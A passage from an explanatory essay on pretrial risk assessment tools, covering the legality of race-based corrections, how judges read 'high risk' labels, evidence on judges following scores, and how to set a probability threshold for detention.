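Purves and Davis reject both comparisons. In their example with drug convictions, race has a very direct effect, because changing only the defendant's race changes the label. A tool could also calculate one score for everyone and adjust it for race at the end. If the final scores were the same as with separate tracks, it would be odd for the order of the steps to matter morally. And to apply the housing rule to a defendant, the court must generalise about a racial group by assuming that people of that race with unstable housing reoffend at a certain rate.

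Their objections are convincing, and the second applies equally to recalibration. Purves and Davis still see a moral difference between separate tracks and separate cutoffs. If the cutoff is higher for Black defendants, every white defendant has a reason to prefer that cutoff. With separate tracks, some people in each group would do better on the other group's track, and greater accuracy could lower false positive rates for both groups. Purves and Davis think this might help tracks survive strict scrutiny.

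Other scholars also think the law allows some uses of race. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that courts should first ask whether a use of race is discrimination, since some race-conscious efforts to reduce bias do not trigger strict scrutiny. The law restricts employers more clearly. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent 2020) notes that they may not use different employment tests for different racial groups, even for good reasons.

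The Constitution sets an easier test for classifications by sex than for those by race, requiring them to be substantially related to an important government objective. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS at his sentencing, partly because the tool took sex into account. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge because including sex made the tool more accurate and he had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him. He had argued that the process was unfair, not that it denied him equal protection, so the case does not settle whether sex-specific scores meet the constitutional test, and it gives even less support to scores that use race.

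Hellman wrote before the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. The majority said that race may not count as a negative or operate as a stereotype, and criticised the universities' broad racial categories. Recalibration is harder to defend after this ruling because it raises the scores of group A's members on account of their race. The Court also said that, outside university admissions, its precedents had recognised only two interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific instances of unlawful discrimination, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A county with proof of unlawful drug arrests by its own police would therefore have a better case for a correction than one that relied on national statistics.

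The majority described admissions as zero-sum, since a place given to one applicant is unavailable to another. This argument applies less well to risk labels because, as Purves and Davis point out, raising the cutoff for one group does not make anyone in the other group more likely to be labelled high risk. This would change if a county had only a fixed number of monitors.

Federal policy changed again in April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact (neutral policies that harm one group more than others). In December, the Justice Department removed these rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs had already been unable to sue under them since 2001. These changes reduce federal pressure on a county to replace a race-blind score that misleads judges about one group, but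 they do not make it easier to correct the score by race.

Race-neutral changes, such as adding housing, dropping a factor or refitting the tool, are easier to defend legally. Hellman's later article, *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, argues that neutral policies that aim to increase racial diversity are lawful because they involve no intent to harm. Some scholars see an obstacle in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion test after few minority candidates did well. Hellman replies that those firefighters had studied for the test and relied on its results, whereas changing a tool for future defendants takes nothing from identifiable people. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, adds that rejecting an old tool and adopting a new one are separate decisions with different legal requirements,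 which gives agencies more flexibility.

### Giving up the scale

A court can also stop using a scale for release decisions. Zottola and colleagues judged Pennington County's failure-to-appear scores unsuitable for setting release conditions and would allow them only to guide voluntary help with getting to court. Limiting the scores to this use could still leave out the Native American defendants at level 1, so offering help to everyone would be safer.

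Correcting the scores by race would not have been enough, because the scale also worked poorly for women. About 60% of women attended all their hearings whether they were at level 1 or level 6, while the share of men who did so fell from 72% to 58%.

A court that drops a scale loses useful information if the scale still ranks people correctly. In the court with rates of 30% and 20% at level 4, arrest rates are higher at level 5 in both groups. If that court dropped the score, nobody would wear a monitor because of it, but judges would have to estimate risk from the charge, the record and the lawyers' arguments. Their estimates could be just as uneven by race and harder to check. Pennington County had less useful information to lose, because its failure-to-appear scale ranked Native American defendants slightly worse than chance.

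Zottola and colleagues also advised the county to consider adding a tool that covers circumstances that can change, such as the Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen. They cite a review that found such tools worked better for Indigenous people than tools based only on fixed history. That research came from other settings, so the county would need to test any new tool on its own defendants.

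They recommended tracking how often judges depart from the PSA's suggested level of supervision, for whom and why, and reviewing a sample of scored cases twice a year. They also called for a new study with a broader group of defendants. That study would require staff to first fill the gaps in the county's records, such as the missing release dates.

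## What the label "high risk" tells a judge

Researchers who test a tool compare outcome rates, but a judge may never see those rates. Pretrial hearings usually last two to five minutes, and the tool's result may reach the judge as a single word, which is quicker to take in than a number but leaves out the rates behind it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that some tools sort people into low, medium and high risk, others place them on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and others give a probability.

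### From a level to a word

Before Kentucky adopted the PSA, its courts used a tool that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. According to a Minneapolis Fed article on that tool, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with 13 points therefore got the same label as one with 6, but a different label from one with 14.

Statistics alone cannot settle where the cutoff for "high risk" should fall. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this choice normative. In New Mexico, the tool has no official "high" label for new arrests, so the table uses the study by Severson and colleagues to show what would happen if a court started the label at different levels. The outcome is any new arrest or criminal charge before the case closed.

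| "High risk" begins at | People labelled | Share of everyone scored | Outcome rate among them | Labelled people without the outcome | Share of all people with the outcome who get the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6 | 772 | 7% | 40% | 460 | 15% |
| Level 5 | 1,639 | 15% | 37% | 1,032 | 29% |
| Level 4 | 3,579 | 33% | 32% | 2,427 | 54% |
| Level 3 | 5,737 | 53% | 28% | 4,147 | 75% |

Moving the cutoff from level 6 to level 4 makes the labelled group more than four times as large, while its outcome rate falls only from 40% to 32%. The row a court should prefer depends on what it does to people with the label. A court that sends them text reminders loses little by starting at level 3, but one that puts them on electronic monitors would monitor more than 4,000 people who had no new arrest or charge.

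Data can still show that some cutoffs make little sense. On New Mexico's failure-to-appear scale, 63.3% of people at level 4 made their court dates, compared with 50% at level 5 and 48.5% at level 6. A "high risk" label that began at level 6 would separate two groups with almost the same attendance, whereas one that began at level 5 would mark a real drop. Whether that drop justifies any restriction is a separate question.

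The PSA's designers decided that its violence flag begins at 4 points, but local officials decide what follows from the scores. Severson and colleagues note that most Utah counties use a standard framework to turn scores into release conditions, while some have their own versions, and that San Francisco raises the supervision level for certain charges regardless of the score.

MDRC warns that such overrides can introduce bias even if the score has none. This happens when the charge adds nothing to the prediction and is more common in one group. Suppose that 20% of people at level 3 have a new arrest regardless of their charge, and that a court treats everyone with a particular charge as high risk. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B at that level face the charge, the court labels people in group A high risk three times as often as people in group B, although both groups are equally likely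 to have a new arrest.

*Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights with 119 signatories, argues that a label hides these choices behind data that look neutral. It calls decisions about how much risk warrants detention "fundamentally political" and says defence lawyers should be able to inspect the cutoffs and the data behind them.

### A ranking

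Once a cutoff exists, a judge can read "high risk" in at least three ways. The most modest is as a ranking, meaning that this person is riskier than most defendants. Researchers who validate tools mainly test this reading. Severson and colleagues check whether success rates fall with each step up the scale, and in New Mexico they do. From level 1 to level 6, the share of people who made their court dates falls from 90% to 48.5%, and the share with no new arrest or charge from 92% to 59.6%.

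A correct ranking can help judges, who do not always rank people well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate the risk of defendants whom New York judges had released or jailed. Judges released people with an estimated risk of 75% almost as often as people with an estimated risk of 48%. They seemed to rely too much on the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people who faced serious charges as dangerous.

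But a rank doesn't measure how often the outcome happens. Suppose New Mexico began sending reminders that halved the rate of missed court dates at every level. About a quarter of the people at level 6 would then miss court, instead of half. They would still be the riskiest 7% of defendants, so a label based on rank would not change. A judge who treated that label as a reason for restrictions would keep restricting them.

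### A probability

On the second reading, the label stands for the chance of a particular outcome. Many people would then take "high" to mean that the outcome is at least more likely than not. New Mexico's figures do not support that for new arrests or charges, since about 60% of people at the highest level had none. Just over half of the people at that level (51.5%) missed a court date.

These rates may be somewhat too low. Severson and colleagues say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout their cases, but their table lists only 83% of the sample as released before trial. If the other 17% were in jail and counted as successes, leaving them out would raise the rates. If they were spread evenly across the levels, the rate of new arrests or charges at level 6 would rise from 40% to about 48%, which is still less than half.

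The gap between rank and probability is much wider for violence. In New Mexico, 12.7% of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7% of people without it. The flag is informative as a ranking because the rate is nearly three times as high, but a prediction that each flagged person will be violent would be wrong about seven times out of eight. It would also miss roughly seven in ten of the people who had a violent arrest or charge, because only 1,388 people had the flag and 9,484 did not.

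New Mexico's report gives violence rates only for the flag, but Kentucky's rates for all six levels of the underlying scale show the same contrast. The rate of violent arrest at level 6 was about five times the rate at level 1 for Black defendants and about nine times for white defendants. But more than 95% of each group at level 6 had no violent arrest.

Severson and colleagues recommend giving judges more information about uncertainty, particularly for predictions of violence. A stated probability should also include the period it covers. Released people in the New Mexico sample spent an average of about 115 days free before their cases closed.

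### A recommendation

In the third reading, "high risk" is advice to detain the person, set bail or order supervision. Esthappan reports that advocates of risk assessment expect judges who follow the scores to use less money bail and less jail. In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The Leadership Conference opposes risk tools altogether, but says that where courts keep them, the tools should recommend release in most cases and never recommend detention. It says a result that does not support immediate release should lead only to a full hearing, and the judge need not see the score.

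Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, explains why a prediction differs from a recommendation. Someone has to decide which action fits each level of risk, and the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. In Kentucky, raising the cutoff for "high" from 14 points to 16 would have extended the recommendation against money bail to more people without changing anyone's predicted risk.

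Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, identify a further problem. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does nothing. A judge who is thinking about cash bail also needs to know what will happen if the court requires it. Imai and colleagues sort people into four types according to what they would do in each case. Here are two invented groups of 100 people, both with the same score:

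| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, with or without bail | 55 | 60 |
| New arrest only without bail | 5 | 25 |
| New arrest either way | 35 | 15 |
| New arrest only with bail | 5 | 0 |
| **Total new arrests if nobody needs bail** | 40 | 40 |
| **Total new arrests if everybody needs bail** | 40 | 15 |

Both groups have a 40% risk without bail, so a perfectly accurate tool gives them the same label. Bail prevents 25 arrests in group Y, but in group X it prevents five and causes five others, perhaps because those people lost their jobs after a few days in jail. A judge who takes the label as advice to set bail will burden group X without reducing its total arrests. Group Y might even deserve priority over a third group with a 60% risk that bail cannot reduce.

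Courts cannot look up which type someone is, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Imai and colleagues offer a way to evaluate decisions, not a working tool that courts could use to identify a person's type. Their criticism of the label still holds, because even a high risk is not a reason for a particular restriction unless the restriction would reduce that risk.

Their data from Utah include recommendations from a local framework that converts PSA scores into advice for or against release without cash bail. Between 16% and 24% of the people it did not recommend for such release had a new arrest or citation within two years, depending on what the judge decided and whether the judge had seen the PSA. Time in jail lowers these rates somewhat. Still, a judge could easily mistake advice against release for a forecast that a new arrest is likely, and would then be wrong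 about at least three people in four.

### Flight, missed hearings and violence in one score

All three readings get worse when one label covers several outcomes. Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, found that most tools at the time combined failure to appear and new crime into a single risk of "pretrial failure". These included the tools used by federal courts and in Virginia, Colorado, Florida and Ohio. The PSA was the notable exception.

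Combining missed court dates and new arrests or charges into one "failure" rate raises the number that a judge sees. In the New Mexico sample, 24% of people missed court and 20% had a new arrest or charge. The combined rate is therefore somewhere between 24%, if everyone with a new arrest or charge also missed court, and 44%, if nobody did both. Only 6% had a violent arrest or charge, so a judge who worries mainly about violence could see a number several times larger than the relevant one.

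A combined score also hides differences that affect the decision. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of failure. The first has a 35% chance of missing a hearing and a 5% chance of a new arrest, and the second has the reverse. Reminders and a lift to court might deal with most of the first person's risk but almost none of the second's. An order to stay away from a victim could help with the second person's risk but would be pointless for the first.

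Gouldin argues that the law permits different responses to the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk that he will commit a new crime. In many states, money bail exists to bring people back to court, and a defendant forfeits it by failing to appear, not by committing a new crime. New Jersey expressly forbids judges to set money bail for public safety. A judge there who sees only a combined "high risk" label can't tell whether it gives any reason to set money bail. Federal law and many state laws also allow detention for dangerousness only in certain kinds of cases.

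The psychological argument is that combining the risks of flight and violence may inflate judges' estimates of both. People tend to judge an event as more likely if examples come to mind easily, and judges easily remember a released defendant who committed a notorious crime. Fear of such a crime can also keep a judge from considering how rare it is. Gouldin thinks separate scores would stop fear of violence from raising estimates of flight, and fear of flight from raising estimates of violence. This is plausible, but it rests on general research about judgment, including studies of judges, and not on a comparison of bail decisions made with combined and separate scores.

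Gouldin's separation is also incomplete, because the article treats every failure to appear as flight. The label "high flight risk" could still mislead a judge about people who simply missed a hearing. The PSA's name for its scale, "failure to appear", is more accurate.

### Chances of success, words and numbers

The Leadership Conference would never allow a tool to label an individual "high risk." If courts continue to use risk tools, it wants the tools to report the chance of success. For example, a tool could state that people similar to the accused had an 80% likelihood of appearing at all their court dates over 18 months. The Leadership Conference argues that the presumption of innocence calls for this wording, and that reporting the chance of failure may lead judges to treat people more harshly.

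A judge may respond differently to an 80% chance of appearing than to a 20% chance of missing court, even though the two are the same fact. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments with invented cases in which the wording of a choice changed the answers of jurors and professional judges, which is called a framing effect. These experiments make the groups' concern reasonable, but they do not show how many more people a judge would release on reading "80% appear" instead of "20% miss court".

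If talking about failure makes judges harsher, talking about success might make them more lenient. The groups would probably welcome that, since the law presumes release. But success rates can also make real differences hard to see. In New Mexico, 95.3% of people without the violence flag and 87.3% of people with it had no violent arrest or charge. Those figures look similar, but the shares who did have one were 4.7% and 12.7%, and the second is nearly three times the first. A judge who sees only the success rates may underestimate how much the risk differs, while one who hears only "three times as likely" may forget that violence remains uncommon. Giving both counts out of 100 avoids either mistake. Of every 100 people with the flag, 13 had a violent arrest or charge and 87 did not, compared with 5 and 95 of every 100 people without it.

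One argument for keeping words is that they are quick and do not suggest more precision than the data allow. New Mexico's figure of 59.6% at the top level has a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 63% and covers only two judicial districts. A percentage borrowed from another jurisdiction can be badly wrong, as the difference between Montana and Boone County shows. Numbers can also mislead judges. The weaknesses Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list include anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later estimates towards it, and neglect of base rates.

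When a judge sees "high risk" without a percentage, another judge can interpret it differently and neither will find out. One might take "high" to mean a 30% chance of a new arrest, and another a 70% chance. If the true rate is 40%, the first will underestimate the risk and the second will greatly overestimate it. A defence lawyer also has little to challenge in the label alone, because there is no figure whose source they can question.

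A court could keep a one-word label because it is quick to read, and print its meaning beside it. For level 6 in New Mexico, the report might read: "Of every 100 people at this level, about 60 had no new arrest or charge before their case closed, and about 40 did." Missed court dates and violence would be on separate lines, and the report would also need to state when the county has no figures of its own. Even then, a judge might rely mostly on the label in a two-minute hearing, which is a reason to leave out "high" if it adds nothing to the counts.

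### How far judges follow the result

A label's meaning in practice also depends on whether judges act on it. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations.

Decisions recorded in Utah suggest much less agreement. Imai and colleagues randomly assigned defendants in four counties so that judges saw the PSA and its recommendation for some of them and not for others. The judges worked from paper files, without a hearing. Their figures for 9,855 cases can be rearranged as follows:

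| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| When it recommended release without cash bail, judge agreed | 20% | 28% |
| When it did not, judge set cash bail | 85% | 84% |

Seeing the recommendation made a difference of 8 percentage points when it was lenient, far more than chance would produce in a sample of this size. Seeing a strict recommendation made almost no difference, because judges already set cash bail for most people. Even when they saw the framework's advice against cash bail, they set it in nearly three-quarters of cases.

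Albright found a larger effect in Kentucky. Judges there could already see each person's risk level when the state added its recommendation against money bail in June 2011, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Among low and moderate cases, decisions without money bail became about 50% more common. Part of that increase may have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously done in about 80% of cases. For cases just below the cutoff for "high", Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in decisions without money bail to the recommendation itself.

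Albright argues that the advice shielded judges from some of the blame if someone they released was arrested again, because part of it would go to whoever had designed the recommendation. On this account, a judge can believe the same thing about a defendant before and after the change and still decide differently. After the change, judges had this protection when they released someone labeled "moderate" but not when they released someone labeled "high."

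The effect on who went home was much smaller. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) estimates that release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. They rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. This is consistent with Albright, who measured whether judges required money, because some people who have to pay do so and go home, and others stay in jail for different reasons. Citing an evaluation by Megan Stevenson, Esthappan adds that Kentucky judges' use of the assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for the tool faded.

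Judges may also use a score more to justify a decision than to reach it. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023 and found that they invoked scores selectively, often to defend punitive conditions. If a judge cites a score only when it supports detention, the score will look influential in the court record, even though the judge might have ordered detention without it. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but they show why counting the hearings in which a judge mentions "high risk" would be a poor measure of the label's effect.

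### The same label for Black and white defendants

Some evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges respond to the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. In a presentation of that research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. In The Intercept (2020), Stevenson interprets a 2019 study with this finding to mean that judges took "moderate" as a sign of low risk for white defendants and of higher risk for Black defendants.

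The comparison is between people with the same score, so the difference does not arise simply because "moderate" covers everything from 6 to 13 points. But Stevenson's interpretation is one of at least two that fit the decisions. Suppose one judge misreads the label, taking "moderate" to mean a 30% chance of failure for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants, and sets bail whenever the chance is above 35%. A second judge takes "moderate" to mean 35% for everyone but applies a double standard, setting bail above 30% for Black defendants and above 40% for white defendants. Both judges would set bail for the Black defendants labeled "moderate" and not for the white defendants with the same label. To tell the two judges apart, researchers would need to ask them what probability they attach to the label, as well as record what they decide.

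Differences between judges could also explain part of the gap. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Different magistrates reached the same result in similar cases only about 55% of the time. Suppose a strict judge follows lenient recommendations 30% of the time and a lenient judge follows them 70% of the time, and each treats Black and white defendants alike. If 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants come before the strict judge, the two judges will follow lenient recommendations 46% of the time for Black defendants and 54% of the time for white defendants. That would still be a serious inequality, but retraining judges to read the label the same way for everyone would not remove it.

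MDRC found no such gap in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Among people with the same risk label (low, medium or high), judges set bail and detained people at similar rates for Black and white defendants. This is evidence against the idea that judges everywhere treat the same label differently by race. It is weaker evidence that the label produced the equal treatment, because most of the changes in release conditions came before staff had completed the risk report, so the report could have had only a small effect on judges. MDRC also found no sign that the reform had changed racial disparities in detention.

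Black defendants in Mecklenburg were more likely to be labelled high risk, so judges who treated everyone with the same label alike would still detain a larger share of Black defendants overall. For example, if a court detains 60% of people labelled high risk and 10% of everyone else, and the label covers 40% of one group and 20% of another, it will detain 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. Whether that difference is fair depends on what the label measures and whether it means the same thing for both groups. A study of judges' consistency cannot answer those questions.

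Randomised trials can show whether giving judges a score changes how they treat each group. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, and received the PSA in some cases but not others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. It found some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

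Later analyses of 1,891 cases reached a similar conclusion, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations about 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it, and this was true across racial groups. This should reassure anyone who feared that the PSA would make racial gaps much worse. But the judges may still have treated Black and white defendants differently, because a gap that exists both with and without the score would produce the same result. A trial of this size could also miss a modest change within one racial group.

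Evidence from outside pretrial courts is less reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a Virginia tool that recommended alternatives to prison at sentencing. Judges' departures from its recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black people. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, and made fewer false positive errors about both Black and white defendants. But the score's influence differed by race when the defendant was high risk. Neither result transfers directly to a bail hearing, because the experiment's participants were not judges and sentencing allows for aims, such as retribution, that have no place in a pretrial decision.

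Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2024 review of 21 articles in which Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that risk tools changed racial disparities, but said few of the studies were of high quality. The review covers different tools, labels and courts, so its overall finding is compatible with judges in Kentucky responding to "moderate" differently by race while judges in Mecklenburg did not. A county that wants to know how its own judges read the label therefore has to compare their decisions at each score.

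## What probability of what harm should justify detention

In New Mexico, 13 of every 100 people with the violence flag had a new violent arrest or charge. A judge who knows this still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to jail someone. The **detention threshold** is the probability of a specified harm above which a court would be right to jail a person before trial. Courts apply some threshold whenever they detain someone as dangerous, but U.S. law gives them little guidance on what it should be.

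### What *United States v. Salerno* decided

Until the 1960s, the stated purpose of bail was to bring people back for trial. Mayson describes in *Dangerous Defendants* how 34 states changed their laws between 1968 and 1984 so that judges could detain people, or restrict their release, because they were dangerous. Congress did the same for federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984. Anthony Salerno, a reputed gangster detained under that act, argued that the Constitution forbids jailing people merely to prevent crimes they might commit.

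The Supreme Court rejected his argument in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It treated such detention as regulation, not punishment, and allowed it when the public's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty. The federal law covered people charged with serious crimes. At a hearing, the government had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no release conditions would reasonably protect others. Detention would still be unconstitutional if officials meant it as punishment or if it was excessive for its purpose.

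The Court did not specify how dangerous a person must be. "Clear and convincing evidence" describes how sure the judge must be, and a judge can be very sure that someone has a 5% chance of committing an assault. Three years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a complaint that the standard for detaining juveniles was too vague, finding "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct".

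In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson tried to work out what number this balancing test implies. At the time, they knew of no statute or court that had tied detention to a numerical probability over a set period.

A court can adopt a probability threshold for detention without stating it. In 2017, New Jersey judges could detain someone solely because the framework attached to the PSA recommended it. From early Kentucky results, Mayson estimated that people the tool classified as high-risk had a 23% chance of any new arrest within six months, and that those it flagged for violence had an 8.6% chance of an arrest for a violent crime. She found almost no public debate about whether such chances were high enough to justify detention.

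### Calculating a threshold

If the test is whether detention prevents more harm than it causes, a court should detain someone only if

probability of the crime × harm of the crime × share of that harm prevented > harm of detention

The threshold is therefore

harm of detention ÷ (harm of the crime × share prevented)

Suppose a court is thinking of jailing a man for 20 days because he might commit a serious assault. It considers the assault as bad for the victim as 100 days in jail, and expects detention to prevent 80% of the harm. The threshold is 20 ÷ (100 × 0.8), or 25%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

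| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Detention lasts 40 days | 50% |
| The assault is as bad as 200 days in jail | 12.5% |
| Detention prevents half of the harm | 40% |
| The feared crime is a burglary as bad as 5 days in jail | 500% |

A threshold above 100% means that detention would do more harm than good even if the crime were certain.

The probability has to cover the same period as the detention. Holding the man for 40 days instead of 20 doubles the threshold, but it also roughly doubles the chance that he would have committed the crime in that time. At a steady rate, an 8.6% chance of a violent arrest within six months is about 1.5% for one month, so a court that compared the six-month figure with one month in jail would greatly overstate the case for detention.

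The share of harm that jail prevents depends on the alternatives. If an order to stay away from the victim would prevent half of the harm, jail would add only 30 percentage points. The threshold in the example would then rise to 67%, ignoring the burden of the order.

Detention can also lead to later crime, because people who lose a job or a home while in jail may become more likely to offend. In *Pretrial detention*, Doleac and Harvey (2021) polled a panel of researchers on this question. Paul Heaton, a panelist, commented that good studies consistently find that detention does not reduce crime in the medium to long term, but disagree about whether it increases crime or has no net effect. Anna Bindler, another panelist, noted that detention might deter other people. Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup* cites a study in which people held for at least a week on misdemeanor charges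 had 11% more new misdemeanor charges within a month of their bail hearings than those released.

If detention prevents no crime overall, no probability would justify it under this formula. But several studies compare people who happened to come before strict or lenient judges, so they mainly measure the effects of detention in borderline cases. Detention may do more good when nearly every judge would agree that someone is dangerous.

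### Harm in dollars

Economists usually measure these harms in money. Mayson imagines ten people who each have a 10% risk of committing an aggravated assault. By one estimate, detaining all ten during their felony cases would cost $403,000, including the value of their lost freedom. It would prevent one assault, which would cost the victim and society an estimated $119,812. Detention would break even only if each person's risk were about 34%.

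That figure depends heavily on the estimates. Mayson reports estimates from about $15,000 to $161,000 for the cost of an assault. At the low end, preventing even a certain assault would not outweigh the $40,300 cost of each detention, while at the high end a probability of about 25% for a single assault would be enough.

The value of freedom is even harder to price. Mayson uses an estimate based on a study that used what defendants paid for bail to value 90 days of liberty at an average of $1,050. People with little money cannot pay much to leave jail, however badly they want to, so this figure probably understates the harm of detention.

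### A day in jail or a burglary

Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare jail with crime directly, without putting a monetary value on either. Stevenson describes the online survey in UVA Law's podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose, for example, between spending a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who preferred the month in jail chose again with a longer term. Finally, respondents wrote how much jail time would be as bad as the crime.

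Respondents imagined themselves both in jail and as the victim of a crime. Stevenson thought that if the questions had been about other people, many respondents would have assumed that the jailed person had done something bad and cared less about that person's suffering. In the median answers, one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious, nonsexual assault.

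Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. Stevenson and Mayson report in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, their summary of the study in The Appeal, that the median answers in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample. Answers also differed little by race, gender or social class.

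If detention prevented all of the harm, these answers would require a court to prevent the following number of crimes for every 100 people it jailed:

| Time in jail | Burglaries | Robberies | Serious assaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 3 days | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| 15 days | 1,500 | 500 | 50 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

So a court could jail people for two weeks if each had about a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. To justify a month in jail, the assault would have to be certain. People held in Pierce County until their cases ended spent an average of 112 days in jail, which by these answers is as bad as nearly four serious assaults.

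Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who meet such a standard. In a validation study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such arrest. If all those arrests were for serious assaults, jailing the group would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented, by the median answer.

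Yet almost 500,000 people are in U.S. jails awaiting trial on any given day. Some are there because they cannot pay bail, though the court did not intend to detain them, and others because they might flee. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that so many people are detained mainly because judges, lawmakers and the public care less about them than about possible victims. To justify jailing someone for a month over a 2.5% risk of serious assault, a court would have to count that person's suffering as one-fortieth of a victim's.

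### How far the survey can be trusted

One reason for doubt is that many violent crimes never lead to an arrest. The lower of the two national rates that Fogliato and colleagues estimated is one arrest for every four aggravated assaults. If that is right, a 2.5% arrest rate would correspond to about a 10% chance of an assault. A court would then impose ten months of jail for each assault it prevented, still far above the median respondent's answer of one month.

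A more serious problem is that the survey did not ask about murder, rape or domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson expected the method to work poorly for these crimes, noting that nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. They suggested that others could add these crimes by assuming how bad each one is compared with the crimes in the survey.

That assumption could change the result. Suppose a murder is as bad as 50 years in jail. The threshold for jailing someone for 30 days to prevent one would then be about a 1 in 600 chance of murder. If 1 in 15 of the violent arrests in the highest-risk group were for murder, the group's monthly risk of a murder arrest would reach that threshold. The 1 in 15 figure is invented and probably much too high, but it shows that the conclusion depends on how common the worst crimes are. A tool that counts all violent arrests together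 doesn't measure the risk of the worst ones. The facts of a case sometimes reveal that risk, and Stevenson and Mayson accept that a court might use them to identify someone dangerous enough to detain.

Multiplying the answers also assumes that every day in jail is equally bad. Stevenson says a month in jail would have to prevent 30 burglaries, because one day is as bad as one burglary. But if the first day is the worst, a month is less than 30 times as bad as a day. Respondents compared a month in jail with a serious assault directly, so that comparison doesn't depend on this assumption.

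People may also be poor at imagining what jail or crime is like, though respondents with personal or family experience of either gave almost the same answers as everyone else. Wording can strongly affect how people judge risk. In an experiment that Mayson cites, most participants thought a 26% risk of violence was enough to commit someone to an institution, but not when the same risk was described as a 74% chance of no violence.

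Answers to similar questions have also varied between studies. *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest essay by Stevenson and Mayson with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, describes how the two pairs developed the method independently. Bambauer and Roth asked about prison sentences and found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

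The survey also leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, and the cost to the state. Stevenson and Mayson reply that both crime and detention have these effects. Crime and mass detention both frighten communities, and policing and jails are both expensive. Stevenson and Mayson did not measure these effects, but they do not expect them to change the main result.

### Would the same risk justify jailing anyone else?

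Another objection is that an arrested person should count for less than a victim because he is probably guilty of something. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* examines that intuition with a thought experiment in which a state starts checking the criminal records of people who visit the driving licence office. It briefly jails visitors with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, the rate among people whom one Florida pretrial tool classified as high risk. Most people would object, and Mayson asks why the state may do the same to a defendant with the same risk.

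Her answer is the **parity principle**: the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for dangerousness than to restrain anyone else who poses an equal risk. The argument is as follows:

1. The only reason for this kind of restraint is the risk that a person will commit a future crime.
2. A defendant and a person with no pending charge can pose the same risk.
3. The state should treat people alike if they are alike in the respect that matters.
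4. So a risk too low to justify jailing the person without a charge is too low to justify jailing the defendant.

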